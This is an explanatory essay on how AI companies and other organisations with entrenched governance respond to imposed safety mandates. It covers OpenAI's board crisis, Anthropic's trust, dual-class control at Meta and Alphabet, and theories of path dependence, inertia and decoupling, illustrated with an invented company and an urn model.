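# How organisations with entrenched governance respond to safety oversight imposed from outside

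## What counts as a change in governance, and how AI companies were governed before regulation

An organisation's governance structure is the set of boards, committees, officers, documents and procedures that determine who decides what, and for what purpose. Founders and funders usually build it to suit their own needs, years before any regulator takes an interest. A government that later wants the organisation to take less risk can impose a mandate, which is a legally binding safety requirement set by statute, regulation, court order or settlement. Governments have imposed mandates on banks, nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and aircraft makers. More recently, they have begun to impose them on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

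Scholars disagree about how far organisations change in response to outside safety oversight, partly because the visible evidence is ambiguous. A new safety committee looks the same on an organisation chart whether it has the power to stop a product or only meets four times a year to read about decisions the chief executive has already taken.

### Marginal and fundamental change

Three questions help to tell such committees apart: whether the formal structure changed (a new body, officer, document or procedure), whether decision rights changed (the power to approve, delay or stop an action such as the release of an AI model), and whether actual decisions and their outcomes changed. A change is marginal if it adds offices, documents or procedures but leaves decision rights and priorities as they were. It is fundamental if it alters who can stop an activity, or the purpose they must serve,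 and affects actual decisions.

At Harrow, an invented company, the chief executive decides when each AI model goes on sale. A new law orders Harrow to create a safety committee. If the chief executive picks its three members, and they receive the test results a week after each launch and write a memo, the change is marginal because the chief executive still decides when models launch. Suppose instead that Harrow's charter forbids any launch without the committee's signature, the chief executive cannot remove the members, and in its second year the committee holds a model back for four months until engineers fix a fault. This change is fundamental if the chief executive would otherwise have launched the model on time.

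A committee that has a veto but never uses it is hard to classify. Harrow's engineers may now fix faults early because they expect a refusal, in which case the veto affects their work even though the minutes don't show it. Or the committee's members may know that they would lose their seats if they refused. To find out, an observer would have to look below the committee for abandoned launches, longer test schedules or money moved into safety work. Decisions can also improve without any change in decision rights, because the chief executive has become more careful. Harrow's customers are then safer for the moment, but the company's governance has not changed, and a successor could quickly undo the improvement.

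### Kinds of mandate

Some mandates require only disclosure. A mild example comes from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Its rules for public benefit corporations cover for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), such a company must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years, covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, and an assessment of its success. The company need not publish the statement unless its own charter or bylaws require it. A disclosure duty doesn't change who has the right to make decisions, so it can affect them only if people read the document and object.

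Other mandates require an internal process, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities before release. Unless the law also specifies what must happen after a bad result, the company can run the tests and release the model anyway. A mandate may instead require a particular structure. Fan and Nguyen, for example, propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. An inspector could easily confirm that the committee exists without learning whether anyone's power had changed.

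A mandate can also set a required result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Examples include a minimum level of capital for a bank, a limit on what a reactor may emit, and a ban on releasing a model that fails a stated test. This kind of mandate can change a company's decisions without changing its committees. It depends on an outcome that the regulator can measure in time, which is hard to find when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Statutes often combine several kinds of mandate.

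A voluntary pledge belongs to none of these categories. In July 2023 the White House obtained commitments on safe development from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection, and eight more companies joined in September. The commitments had no legal force of their own. Self-imposed rules are a less obvious case, because a corporate charter, a class of shares or a trust can legally bind a company, sometimes tightly, even though no outsider imposed it. Nearly everything that governed AI companies before 2025 was self-imposed in this way.

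### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture, with plans to put in $1 billion over time. Altman liked the nonprofit form because it carried no duty to shareholders. In an early email to Musk, he suggested that a group of five, including the two of them, govern the venture and decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer was not obvious. The founders soon began to doubt the nonprofit form. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a company statement written for its court fight with Musk, reproduces remarks from 2017 in which Musk discussed moving to a corporate form. Musk left the board in February 2018.

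OpenAI first rebuilt its governance because it needed money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, saying that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff and that no existing legal form would let it raise them while keeping its mission first. Investors and employees could now earn a limited return. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter, its published mission statement, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

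Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and its investment later grew to $13.75 billion, much of it provided as cloud computing. Microsoft received no seat on the board. Its licences covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI.

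On paper, the directors of 2023 had about as much power as a mission-minded board could want. They could dismiss the chief executive, refuse payouts and cut the largest investor off from the most valuable future product, and they had no shareholders to vote them out.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

When the board used that power on 17 November 2023, its members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman took no part in the meeting. OpenAI (2023) announced the same day that the board had dismissed Altman as chief executive because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

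The directors named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new laboratory of their own, with jobs for any OpenAI employee who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of Bloomberg reporting. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal, also signed, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book about the company. Znews' *Sự thật về cha đẻ ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese digest of a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the investor Josh Kushner suspended a deal valued at $86 billion and would complete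 it only if Altman returned.

Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, as Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

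The evidence that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety is thin. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The review is weaker evidence because Taylor and Summers, who owed their board seats to the settlement, oversaw it, and because, as Znews relays, it produced no written report.

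Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 supports WilmerHale's account of the cause, though it is more critical of Altman. Newsday reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Sutskever had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Others said Altman resisted the board's oversight. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The dispute seems to have been over whether the board could supervise its chief executive at all. This matters for safety even if no particular model was at issue, because directors who cannot get straight answers cannot judge a release.

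The directors lost because, although they could lawfully dismiss Altman, they could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. Murati, who had brought her own complaints about Altman to the board, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had he not returned. The 2019 restructuring contributed to the directors' defeat by letting OpenAI recruit with startup-like equity. By 2023, staff therefore had a financial interest in keeping the company together, in addition to any loyalty they felt.

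Another explanation lies mainly in the board's conduct. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026), experts blamed poor governance more than bad legal advice. A board that had prepared its case and a successor to Altman might have withstood the pressure to reinstate him, so this one failure does not show whether any mission board could.

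The formal structure hardly changed. The nonprofit kept control, and the new board had the same written powers as before, though it added governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and several committees. But the board's membership had changed, and so had everyone's expectations of what would happen if directors tried such a thing again. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the reversal effectively neutered the board's capacity to act independently. Their conclusion is as much a prediction as a finding, but it gives a reason to judge decision rights by what happens when someone exercises them.

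By 2024 OpenAI also had a layered procedure for dangerous capabilities, which *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes. A Preparedness Team tests models and reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether to escalate a case and can recommend precautions. The company's leadership then decides what to do, and the board can veto that decision or order a different one. Caputo objects that the chief executive appoints the advisory group, merely consulting the board, and that its members serve for a year with no protection against removal. The directors therefore rely on information from people the chief executive selects. The board's own safety and security committee was at first not independent of the chief executive either, since Sam Altman was a member in August 2024. The next month OpenAI announced an independent version led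 by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in late 2020 and wanted a different arrangement. They made it a Delaware public benefit corporation whose certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. This legal form permits directors to pursue the public benefit more than it requires them to. The statute does not specify how much weight the public benefit should get, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders.

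The trust is meant to fill that gap. It has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the original five; after that, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passes or the company reaches fundraising milestones. They are also entitled to notice of certain major actions. They cannot overrule a decision or dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they could stop a release only through the directors they choose.

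How firm all this is depends on who can undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the outside counsel who designed the trust, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors can also agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a board majority, presumably because after that they would be bargaining with their own appointees. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees, and the supermajority required grows over time. The company and certain long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust, but nobody who represents the public has that right under the arrangement described.

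*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details outsiders would need to judge the risk. A version of the post on LessWrong notes in the trust's favour that Amazon and Google, the largest corporate investors, held no voting shares and so would not count towards a supermajority. It also notes that two of the five trustees, the ones with AI safety expertise, had left, and that nobody had replaced them by the end of May 2024.

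Up to 2024, the trust had faced no open conflict with investors or management, so its strength was unknown. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust remained in place after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, with authority to appoint most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

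The other large developers had no outside body of this kind. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal status but did not get it. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory has internal review councils, but the management of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, has final authority over releases. Alphabet's two founders hold a majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each.

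Meta has a similar share structure, which gives Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chief executive and chairman, a majority of the votes with a minority of the shares. He can replace the directors, so he could remove the members of any safety committee of Meta's board.

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, with himself as sole director. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* notes that Nevada law requires such a company to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. This disclosure rule is stricter than the one Delaware applies to its own benefit corporations, but it did not divide Musk's authority within xAI.

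### Why early choices are costly to alter

Lawyers wrote most of these features into documents when the companies were small, and other people have since come to rely on them. OpenAI's founding charter is the clearest example. A charity cannot simply hand its assets to investors, and state attorneys general enforce this restriction. When OpenAI converted its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in 2025, the negotiations with two attorneys general took 18 months, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

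Share classes are hard to alter because the people who would lose by the change often hold the votes needed to make it. Meta's other shareholders, even voting together, cannot end Zuckerberg's control without his agreement. Anthropic's trust becomes harder to remove each year because the required supermajority rises.

Investor contracts can protect a company's original governance or push it to change. OpenAI's 2019 agreements put the mission ahead of returns, and the AGI clause gave Microsoft a stake in how OpenAI defined the term. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, a figure with no obvious connection to what a system can do. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it remove the nonprofit's control and the cap on returns within two years. If it failed, investors could demand their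 money back or a new valuation. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* puts the amount at risk across two funding rounds at $26.6 billion plus interest.

Scholars have five main accounts of how organisations with structures like these respond to a mandate. Theorists of path dependence, the process by which early steps narrow later choices, expect an organisation to change only marginally, because leaving its old course becomes harder every year. Sociologists who study decoupling, the gap between formal policy and actual practice, expect the organisation to set up whatever the law requires but go on making decisions as before. Political scientists who follow institutions over decades argue that small additions to old rules can add up to a different institution. Students of industrial disasters point to organisations that a catastrophe and a strong mandate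 together transformed within a few years. Economists expect commercial incentives, such as revenue and competition, to determine how much any mandate achieves.

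## The case that history limits organisations to small changes

Economists developed the idea of path dependence to explain why a market can settle on one technology and keep it after a better one appears. The usual cause is increasing returns, which means that each step along a course makes the next more rewarding. The economic history entry *Path dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of the railways it connects with use the same one. The economist Paul David gave the best-known case in 1985. Offices bought typewriters with the QWERTY keyboard because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. QWERTY therefore survived for a century against rivals that David considered more efficient.

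Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the process in a market where people choose in turn between technologies that improve as they gain users. Chance gives one technology an early lead, which improves it, and later users follow the earlier ones. The market can end in lock-in, where nobody switches even if another technology would have served everyone better had it won the early users. Someone who knew all about supply and demand could not have predicted the winner, and standard taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

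Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applied the argument to politics and held that some courses of action are almost impossible to reverse once begun. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists four features that in his view make politics especially prone to this. Political action is collective, so people back the groups that others already back. Politics is dense with institutions, and each new one builds on those around it. People in authority can use it to gain more. And politics is so complex and opaque that mistakes can go uncorrected for years. Companies share several of these features. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, can use his control of Meta to protect that control.

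### The arithmetic of starting early

A simple game named after the mathematician George Pólya shows why timing matters. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red five times in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6, or 1/6. The urn then holds six reds and one black, so the next draw will be red with probability 6/7. But before the first draw, every number of red draws from none to five is equally likely, so the starting position does not help predict the result.

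If an outsider adds one black ball before the first draw, red's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the outsider waits until the urn has grown to 100 balls, 90 of them red, adding one black ball cuts red's share only from 90% to about 89%. The outsider would then have to add 170 black balls to bring red's share down to a third.

Later draws do not, on average, enlarge or undo the outsider's effect. If R of the N balls are red, the next draw raises red's share to (R + 1)/(N + 1) with probability R/N, and otherwise lowers it to R/(N + 1). Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average exactly R/N. The expected share therefore stays where the outsider left it, at 1/3 after the early intervention and about 89% after the late one, so the late intervention's small effect lasts on average.

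Luck can still move the share of red, but by less and less as the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. Once the urn holds 90 red balls out of 100, the share will usually end within about three percentage points of 90%. Black always keeps some share of the urn, whereas in Arthur's markets one technology can take everything if increasing returns are strong enough.

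### How an organisation gets stuck

In *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009), Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch adapted the idea to single organisations and divided the process into three phases. In the preformation phase, managers have a wide choice, although existing routines and culture already favour some options. The formation phase begins when one choice happens to set off a self-reinforcing process that makes alternatives steadily less attractive. In the lock-in phase, one pattern is so dominant that even newcomers adopt it. The organisation still has some room for variation, unlike a market that has standardised on one keyboard. Sydow and his co-authors compare this room to a corridor that people can move about in but find very hard to leave.

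The authors identify four mechanisms that could drive the process. Suppose that Harrow, the invented AI company from the previous section, launched its first models quickly because it was short of cash, and then went on launching one every quarter:

- Coordination: every team plans its work around the quarterly launch, and a team that kept a different calendar would hold up the others.
- Complementarity: sales contracts, bonuses and rented computing capacity all suit frequent launches, so changing any one of them alone causes trouble with the rest.
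- Learning: engineers become very good at quick launches and get no practice at long test programmes.
- Adaptive expectations: staff and customers favour quick launches because they expect everyone else to.

By the time a law requires a safety committee, Harrow may have plenty of cash and no longer have its original reason for hurrying. But a committee member's request for four months of tests will still conflict with the calendar, the contracts, the bonuses and the engineers' habits. Expectations can also change behaviour very quickly. In November 2023, as OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, each signature probably made staying behind less attractive.

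A pattern can spread well beyond the people who started it. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) describes a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation with extremely long working hours. The organisation had come to recruit staff, price projects and schedule internal meetings on the assumption that people would work those hours. A manager who wanted to shorten the working day would have had to change these practices as well.

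Michael Hannan and John Freeman reached a similar conclusion in 1984 with a different argument, which they called structural inertia. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out its steps. Outsiders prefer to deal with organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure day after day, so it formalises its goals and standardises its routines. These then become hard to change, and harder still as the organisation gets older and larger. An organisation that tries to change its core anyway becomes more likely to fail. In this account, inertia is a by-product of the reliability and accountability that outsiders value. Regulation may add to it, since a regulator who demands documented procedures gives a company another reason to keep the ones it has.

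Hannan and Freeman considered some features of an organisation more rigid than others. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) restates these core features as mission, form of authority, technology and marketing strategy. A reporting duty or a new compliance office changes none of them. A law that gave someone other than the chief executive the power to stop a release would alter the form of authority, and a law that changed the purpose of the power would alter the mission. Fundamental change, as defined in the previous section, is therefore the kind that inertia theorists consider most dangerous to the organisation.

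The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on the features that were typical or appropriate when they were founded. Later writers call this imprinting. *Imprinting*, in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, supports the idea with a good deal of historical evidence that organisations from the same period and region are disproportionately alike. An imprint is there from the start, whereas nobody can foresee where a path will lead. Anthropic's trust, which its founders designed early on, looks more like an imprint. OpenAI's dependence on outside capital looks more like a path, because each round of spending on computing and staff created a need for the next.

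### What happened when young firms changed their founders' model

The closest thing to a direct test comes from a Stanford University project on young technology firms in Silicon Valley. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used a panel of 173 firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, medical technology and related fields. The firms had at least ten employees, and few were more than ten years old when researchers first visited in 1994 and 1995. Usable figures on staff turnover came from 101 of the firms and gave 327 annual observations between 1991 and 1995.

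The researchers asked a founder of each firm what model of organisation he or she had originally intended, and asked the chief executive at the time of the interview what model the firm was using. They coded the answers on three dimensions: what tied employees to the firm (affection for it, interesting work or money), how the firm controlled work (through peers and culture, professional standards, formal procedures or the boss's direct supervision), and what it hired for (skills, long-term potential or cultural fit). Most answers fell into or near five combinations. In the most common, the "engineering" model, firms attracted people with interesting work, relied on peers for control and hired for skills. A "bureaucracy" differed only in using formal procedures for control.

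Turnover rose with the number of dimensions on which the chief executive's model differed from the founder's. The simplest regression implies annual turnover of about 7% with no dimensions changed, 11% with one, 15% with two and 21% with all three. Baron and colleagues give the gap between the extremes as 3.92 percentage points, but they calculated it by squaring the difference between two square roots. Their coefficients imply a gap of about 14 points. The relationship was almost as strong when they controlled for the firm's size, age, industry, funding and changes of chief executive.

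Long-serving employees seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each dimension changed, the share of staff with five years' service or more was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher. Among the 54 firms with complete financial data, those with higher turnover later had slower revenue growth. Hannan and colleagues later tracked the Stanford firms over a longer period. According to the summary by Hsu, Baron and colleagues in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, firms that had altered the founder's model were three times as likely to fail as those that had kept it.

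Earlier work on the same firms also provided evidence of an imprint. The founder's original model predicted how heavily staffed with managers and administrators a firm was years later, while the current chief executive's model did not.

These results fit the theory of inertia, but they are less discouraging for a regulator than they first appear. More than half of the firms had changed at least one dimension within a few years of their founding, so the original models could be changed, though doing so was disruptive. Firms were much more likely to have kept the model intact if a founder was still chief executive (57%) than if someone else had taken over (23%). Turnover also varied with the direction of change. The sixteen firms that moved to bureaucracy from the engineering model, or from one that fitted no type, had significantly higher turnover than firms that kept such models. The single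 firm that went from bureaucracy to engineering had unusually low turnover. Safety mandates generally push companies towards formal procedures, which is the direction that Silicon Valley's engineers disliked.

The study cannot show that changing a firm's employment model caused people to leave. The researchers did not know exactly when each model changed, so some firms may have changed theirs because people were already leaving. Baron and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because their interviewees often described changes of culture as divisive and never described them as a response to turnover. A bigger problem in applying the study to outside oversight is that the firms' own leaders and investors chose these changes, which concerned employment. A legal duty to test AI models might drive out fewer people, since staff could not blame the chief executive for it or escape it by moving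 to a rival under the same law. But it might still drive out the people most committed to working fast.

### Hindsight, measurement and managers

Critics object that path dependence explains stability only after the fact. An analyst who finds an organisation that failed to adapt can nearly always find an early decision to blame. Page (2006) observed in *Path Dependence* that the concept had grown to cover almost any process in which someone can find or claim evidence of increasing returns. Sydow and colleagues cite Intel's exit from memory chips, its original business, as a case in which a path dissolved as a by-product of other decisions, but if Intel had kept making memory chips and gone bankrupt, it would have been an equally good example of lock-in.

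The theory's defenders have answered by narrowing it. Sydow and colleagues argue that to establish path dependence, a researcher must show that a pattern persists although a better alternative exists, identify the self-reinforcing mechanism behind it, and trace that mechanism back to the events that set it off. In a later article, they add that lock-in is rare and that most decisions and routines never become path dependent. This keeps the theory from being empty, but if lock-in is rare, nobody can assume that a particular bank or AI company will resist a mandate just because the organisation is old.

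The objection that researchers rarely measure lock-in is harder to answer. Most studies are historical cases, and someone trying to watch a path form might wait years without knowing whether one would. Proving lock-in also requires showing that a better alternative exists and that the organisation cannot adopt it. Sydow and colleagues concede that when the harm is still in the future, empirical proof may be impossible and researchers have to rely on good reasoning. The harm that safety governance addresses is usually of this kind. Nobody can readily show that a different committee at Harrow would have prevented a catastrophe that has not happened. The Stanford figures do not provide the missing evidence, since they measure how much change harmed the firms that did change.

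Another objection is that the urn model leaves out managers. A chief executive can order every team to adopt a new test procedure and dismiss anyone who refuses, but path dependence began as a theory of markets, where nobody has that authority. Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau (2019) examined the problem with a computer simulation in *Can hierarchy hold back the dynamics of self-reinforcing processes?* Formal authority prevailed at first, then its influence faded, and the self-reinforcing process ended in lock-in. The simulation shows that managers can fail to stop such a process under the modellers' assumptions. It does not measure how often real managers fail, and the Stanford firms that changed course under new chief executives are evidence that many succeed.

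Sydow and colleagues think that people inside a fully developed path are unlikely to break it, and that a break normally needs a view or a shock from outside. Replacing the chief executive can help but does not guarantee a break. Because a regulator is outside the organisation, the theory allows that a mandate from a regulator could work, especially after a disaster.

The urn model also predicts a small effect only when the outsider intervenes once. Suppose the urn starts with 90 red balls out of 100, and the outsider adds a black ball after every draw. Red's expected share falls to about 52% after 100 draws and keeps falling. A law that an agency enforces every year, or that legislators keep extending, is more like this repeated intervention than a single one. Sydow and colleagues' corridor would have to be very rigid to withstand it. Political scientists who study layering start from much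 the same observation, that small additions can accumulate into a large change.

### What the argument implies for a safety mandate

A path dependence theorist would expect an established company under an ordinary mandate to change only marginally. From outside, this can look identical to symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the required form to satisfy outsiders. But under path dependence, managers may sincerely want to comply and still be unable to because of the company's contracts, skills and schedules.

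A more distinctive prediction is that the same law should change a two-year-old company more than a twenty-year-old one, and that a rule about a new activity should have more effect than a rule about one that already has customers and budgets. If organisations behave like the urn, legislators who wait until AI companies have settled their structures will need far stronger measures to achieve the same result.

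Success should also depend on which mechanism keeps the old pattern in place. If the obstacle is coordination, people will switch if they are confident that others will, and a law can give them that confidence by setting one date for everyone. Obstacles that come from learning are harder to overcome. Sydow and colleagues point out that a new practice starts out worse than an old one that people have spent years perfecting, so it may need a costly subsidy while it catches up. A mandate for longer safety tests might fail for lack of experienced testers even if nobody opposed it.

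If a mandate does change an organisation's core, the inertia theorists expect senior staff to leave, schedules to slip and perhaps the risk of failure to rise. An AI company is badly placed to absorb this damage because its researchers can find work elsewhere in days, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

Evidence against the claim that history limits organisations to small changes would have to come from mature organisations that had suffered no recent catastrophe. In each, an ordinary mandate would have transferred the power to stop an activity to people whom the chief executive could not remove. Those people would have used it against the company's commercial interest, and the arrangement would have lasted for years without an exodus or a collapse. One such organisation could be an exception, since lock-in is rare according to the theory. A series of them would refute the claim, especially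 if the mandates had changed old companies as much as young ones. A company's failure to change would prove little in support of the claim unless the law had required a substantial change.

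## The case that organisations adopt the required form and keep their practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and companies readily adopt the offices and procedures that outsiders regard as proper, whether or not these help with the work. An organisation with the expected structure looks legitimate, so it has less trouble attracting money and official approval. Path dependence theorists, by contrast, think organisations change little because change is hard.

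The expected structure often hinders daily work, though, because a general rule for hospitals may not suit any particular ward. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders and letting daily work follow practical needs. Managers keep the two separate by describing goals vaguely, avoiding close inspection and trusting that professionals are doing their jobs.

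In the late 1980s and early 1990s, outsiders were pressing large American corporations to show that they had their managers under control. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed share repurchase programmes over six years. Some companies bought back their shares as announced, but others adopted a programme and left it largely symbolic.

An organisation may fall short of its formal policy without intending to deceive anyone. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals, found that companies under identical pressure differed in how and why their practice departed from their policy. Where local managers responded without company-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A regulator would want to know which, because fines may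 deter managers who are faking compliance, but others may need clearer instructions or more staff.

### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

A company can also carry out a policy faithfully and get nothing from it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling. They distinguish it from policy–practice decoupling, in which managers fail to carry out the policy, and argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential. Outsiders now press organisations to show that their practices match their policies, so it is harder to adopt a policy and ignore it. Organisations then put effort into monitoring activities whose results nobody can clearly see. Their internal structures grow more complex, one reform follows another, and money is diverted from their core goals.

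Strict safety regulators can make companies more likely to adopt the required form without changing their practice. To check that companies follow a rule, inspectors need uniform tests that are easy to verify. If nobody knows which tests predict a rare catastrophe, tougher enforcement may lead companies to thoroughly perform tests that don't predict one.

Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of 'Decoupling'*, complains that scholars use "decoupling" for gaps at quite different levels. He separates a country's law from a company's policy. He also separates practices, which managers can largely choose, from outcomes such as share prices, which they can only influence. These distinctions give him five types of decoupling. The examples here are invented.

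| Type | The gap | A safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice, type 1 | A company does not follow its own policy | Harrow's rules require two weeks of tests before a launch, and teams that are running late skip them |
| Policy–practice, type 2 | Companies do not put the law into practice | A statute requires an independent engineer to approve each reactor restart, and plant managers go on approving restarts themselves |
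| Means–ends, type 1 | A company follows its policy but does not get the result it expected | Harrow runs every test, but the tests cannot detect the fault that later harms users |
| Means–ends, type 2 | A law does not have the intended result within companies | A statute limits shifts on oil platforms, and crews are as exhausted as before |
| Means–ends, type 3 | A law does not have the intended result for the country | Licensed AI companies have fewer accidents, but the national total stays the same because customers move to unlicensed developers |

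The types can overlap. The platform crews may be exhausted because the operator ignored the statute, or because it complied and they still slept badly. Schnyder treats the cause as a separate question, but it is the main question for anyone trying to fix the law, because it determines whether the rule needs inspectors to enforce it or has to be rewritten.

Policy and practice can also match when the policy has changed nothing. Desai (2026) found that American police agencies were more likely to adopt formal community policing policies if they already used the practices more often. An inspector who visited afterwards would see officers following the policy, but could not tell whether it had changed their behaviour without knowing what they did before.

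### Shareholder law in four countries

Schnyder tested his categories on laws that protect small shareholders from boards and managers. Companies can weaken these shareholders by departing from one vote per share, as Meta and Alphabet do with shares that keep their founders in control. If companies put stronger shareholder laws into practice, such departures should become less common.

His data cover 776 of the largest listed companies in the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom between 1990 and 2010. He measured the law with a Cambridge index of ten shareholder rights, and practice by counting how many of eight devices for distorting votes each company used. Companies used 1.2 on average, and none used more than four. He measured outcomes by the size of the largest shareholder's stake and the company's market value.

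In the four countries taken together, companies did not use fewer devices as legal protection grew, and one of the two regressions showed a small increase. The results differed sharply by country. Stronger protection went with fewer devices in the United Kingdom, where the relationship was strongest, and in Switzerland, with slightly fewer in Sweden, and with more in the Netherlands. The outcomes were closer to what legislators would have hoped for, since stronger protection went with less concentrated ownership and, less consistently, with higher market values. Schnyder concludes that policy–practice decoupling occurred in some places but means–ends decoupling did not. If investors responded to the law while many companies kept their voting rules, they must have been responding to something other than those rules.

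Schnyder points to legal style to explain why the countries differed. British shareholders are more willing to sue, so company insiders have more reason to take a new right seriously, while the three continental countries have a tradition of settling disputes through negotiation. Switzerland fits this explanation badly, since it shares that tradition but had the second-strongest effect. Schnyder suggests that its financial centre had moved closer to British and American ways. Weak government cannot easily explain the differences, because all four countries rank in the top tenth of 176 on an index of state capacity, a government's ability to put its decisions into effect.

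Legal style is a plausible explanation, but four countries, one of which doesn't fit neatly, are too few to establish it. The estimates for single countries are also less certain than their significance levels suggest. The legal index has one value per country per year, and the regressions include a separate effect for each year, so within one country they cannot properly separate the effect of the law from that of anything else that happened in the same year.

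In 2016, Mauro Guillén and Laurence Capron compared countries with stronger and weaker governments. According to Schnyder, they found that stock markets generally developed further as legal protection for shareholders increased, and that the law had more effect where the state was more capable. Guillén and Capron took the second result as evidence that companies in capable states put the law into practice more fully. Schnyder objects that they never observed companies' practices. They instead measured the size and activity of national stock markets, which no manager chooses. In his terms, they tested for type 3 means–ends decoupling.

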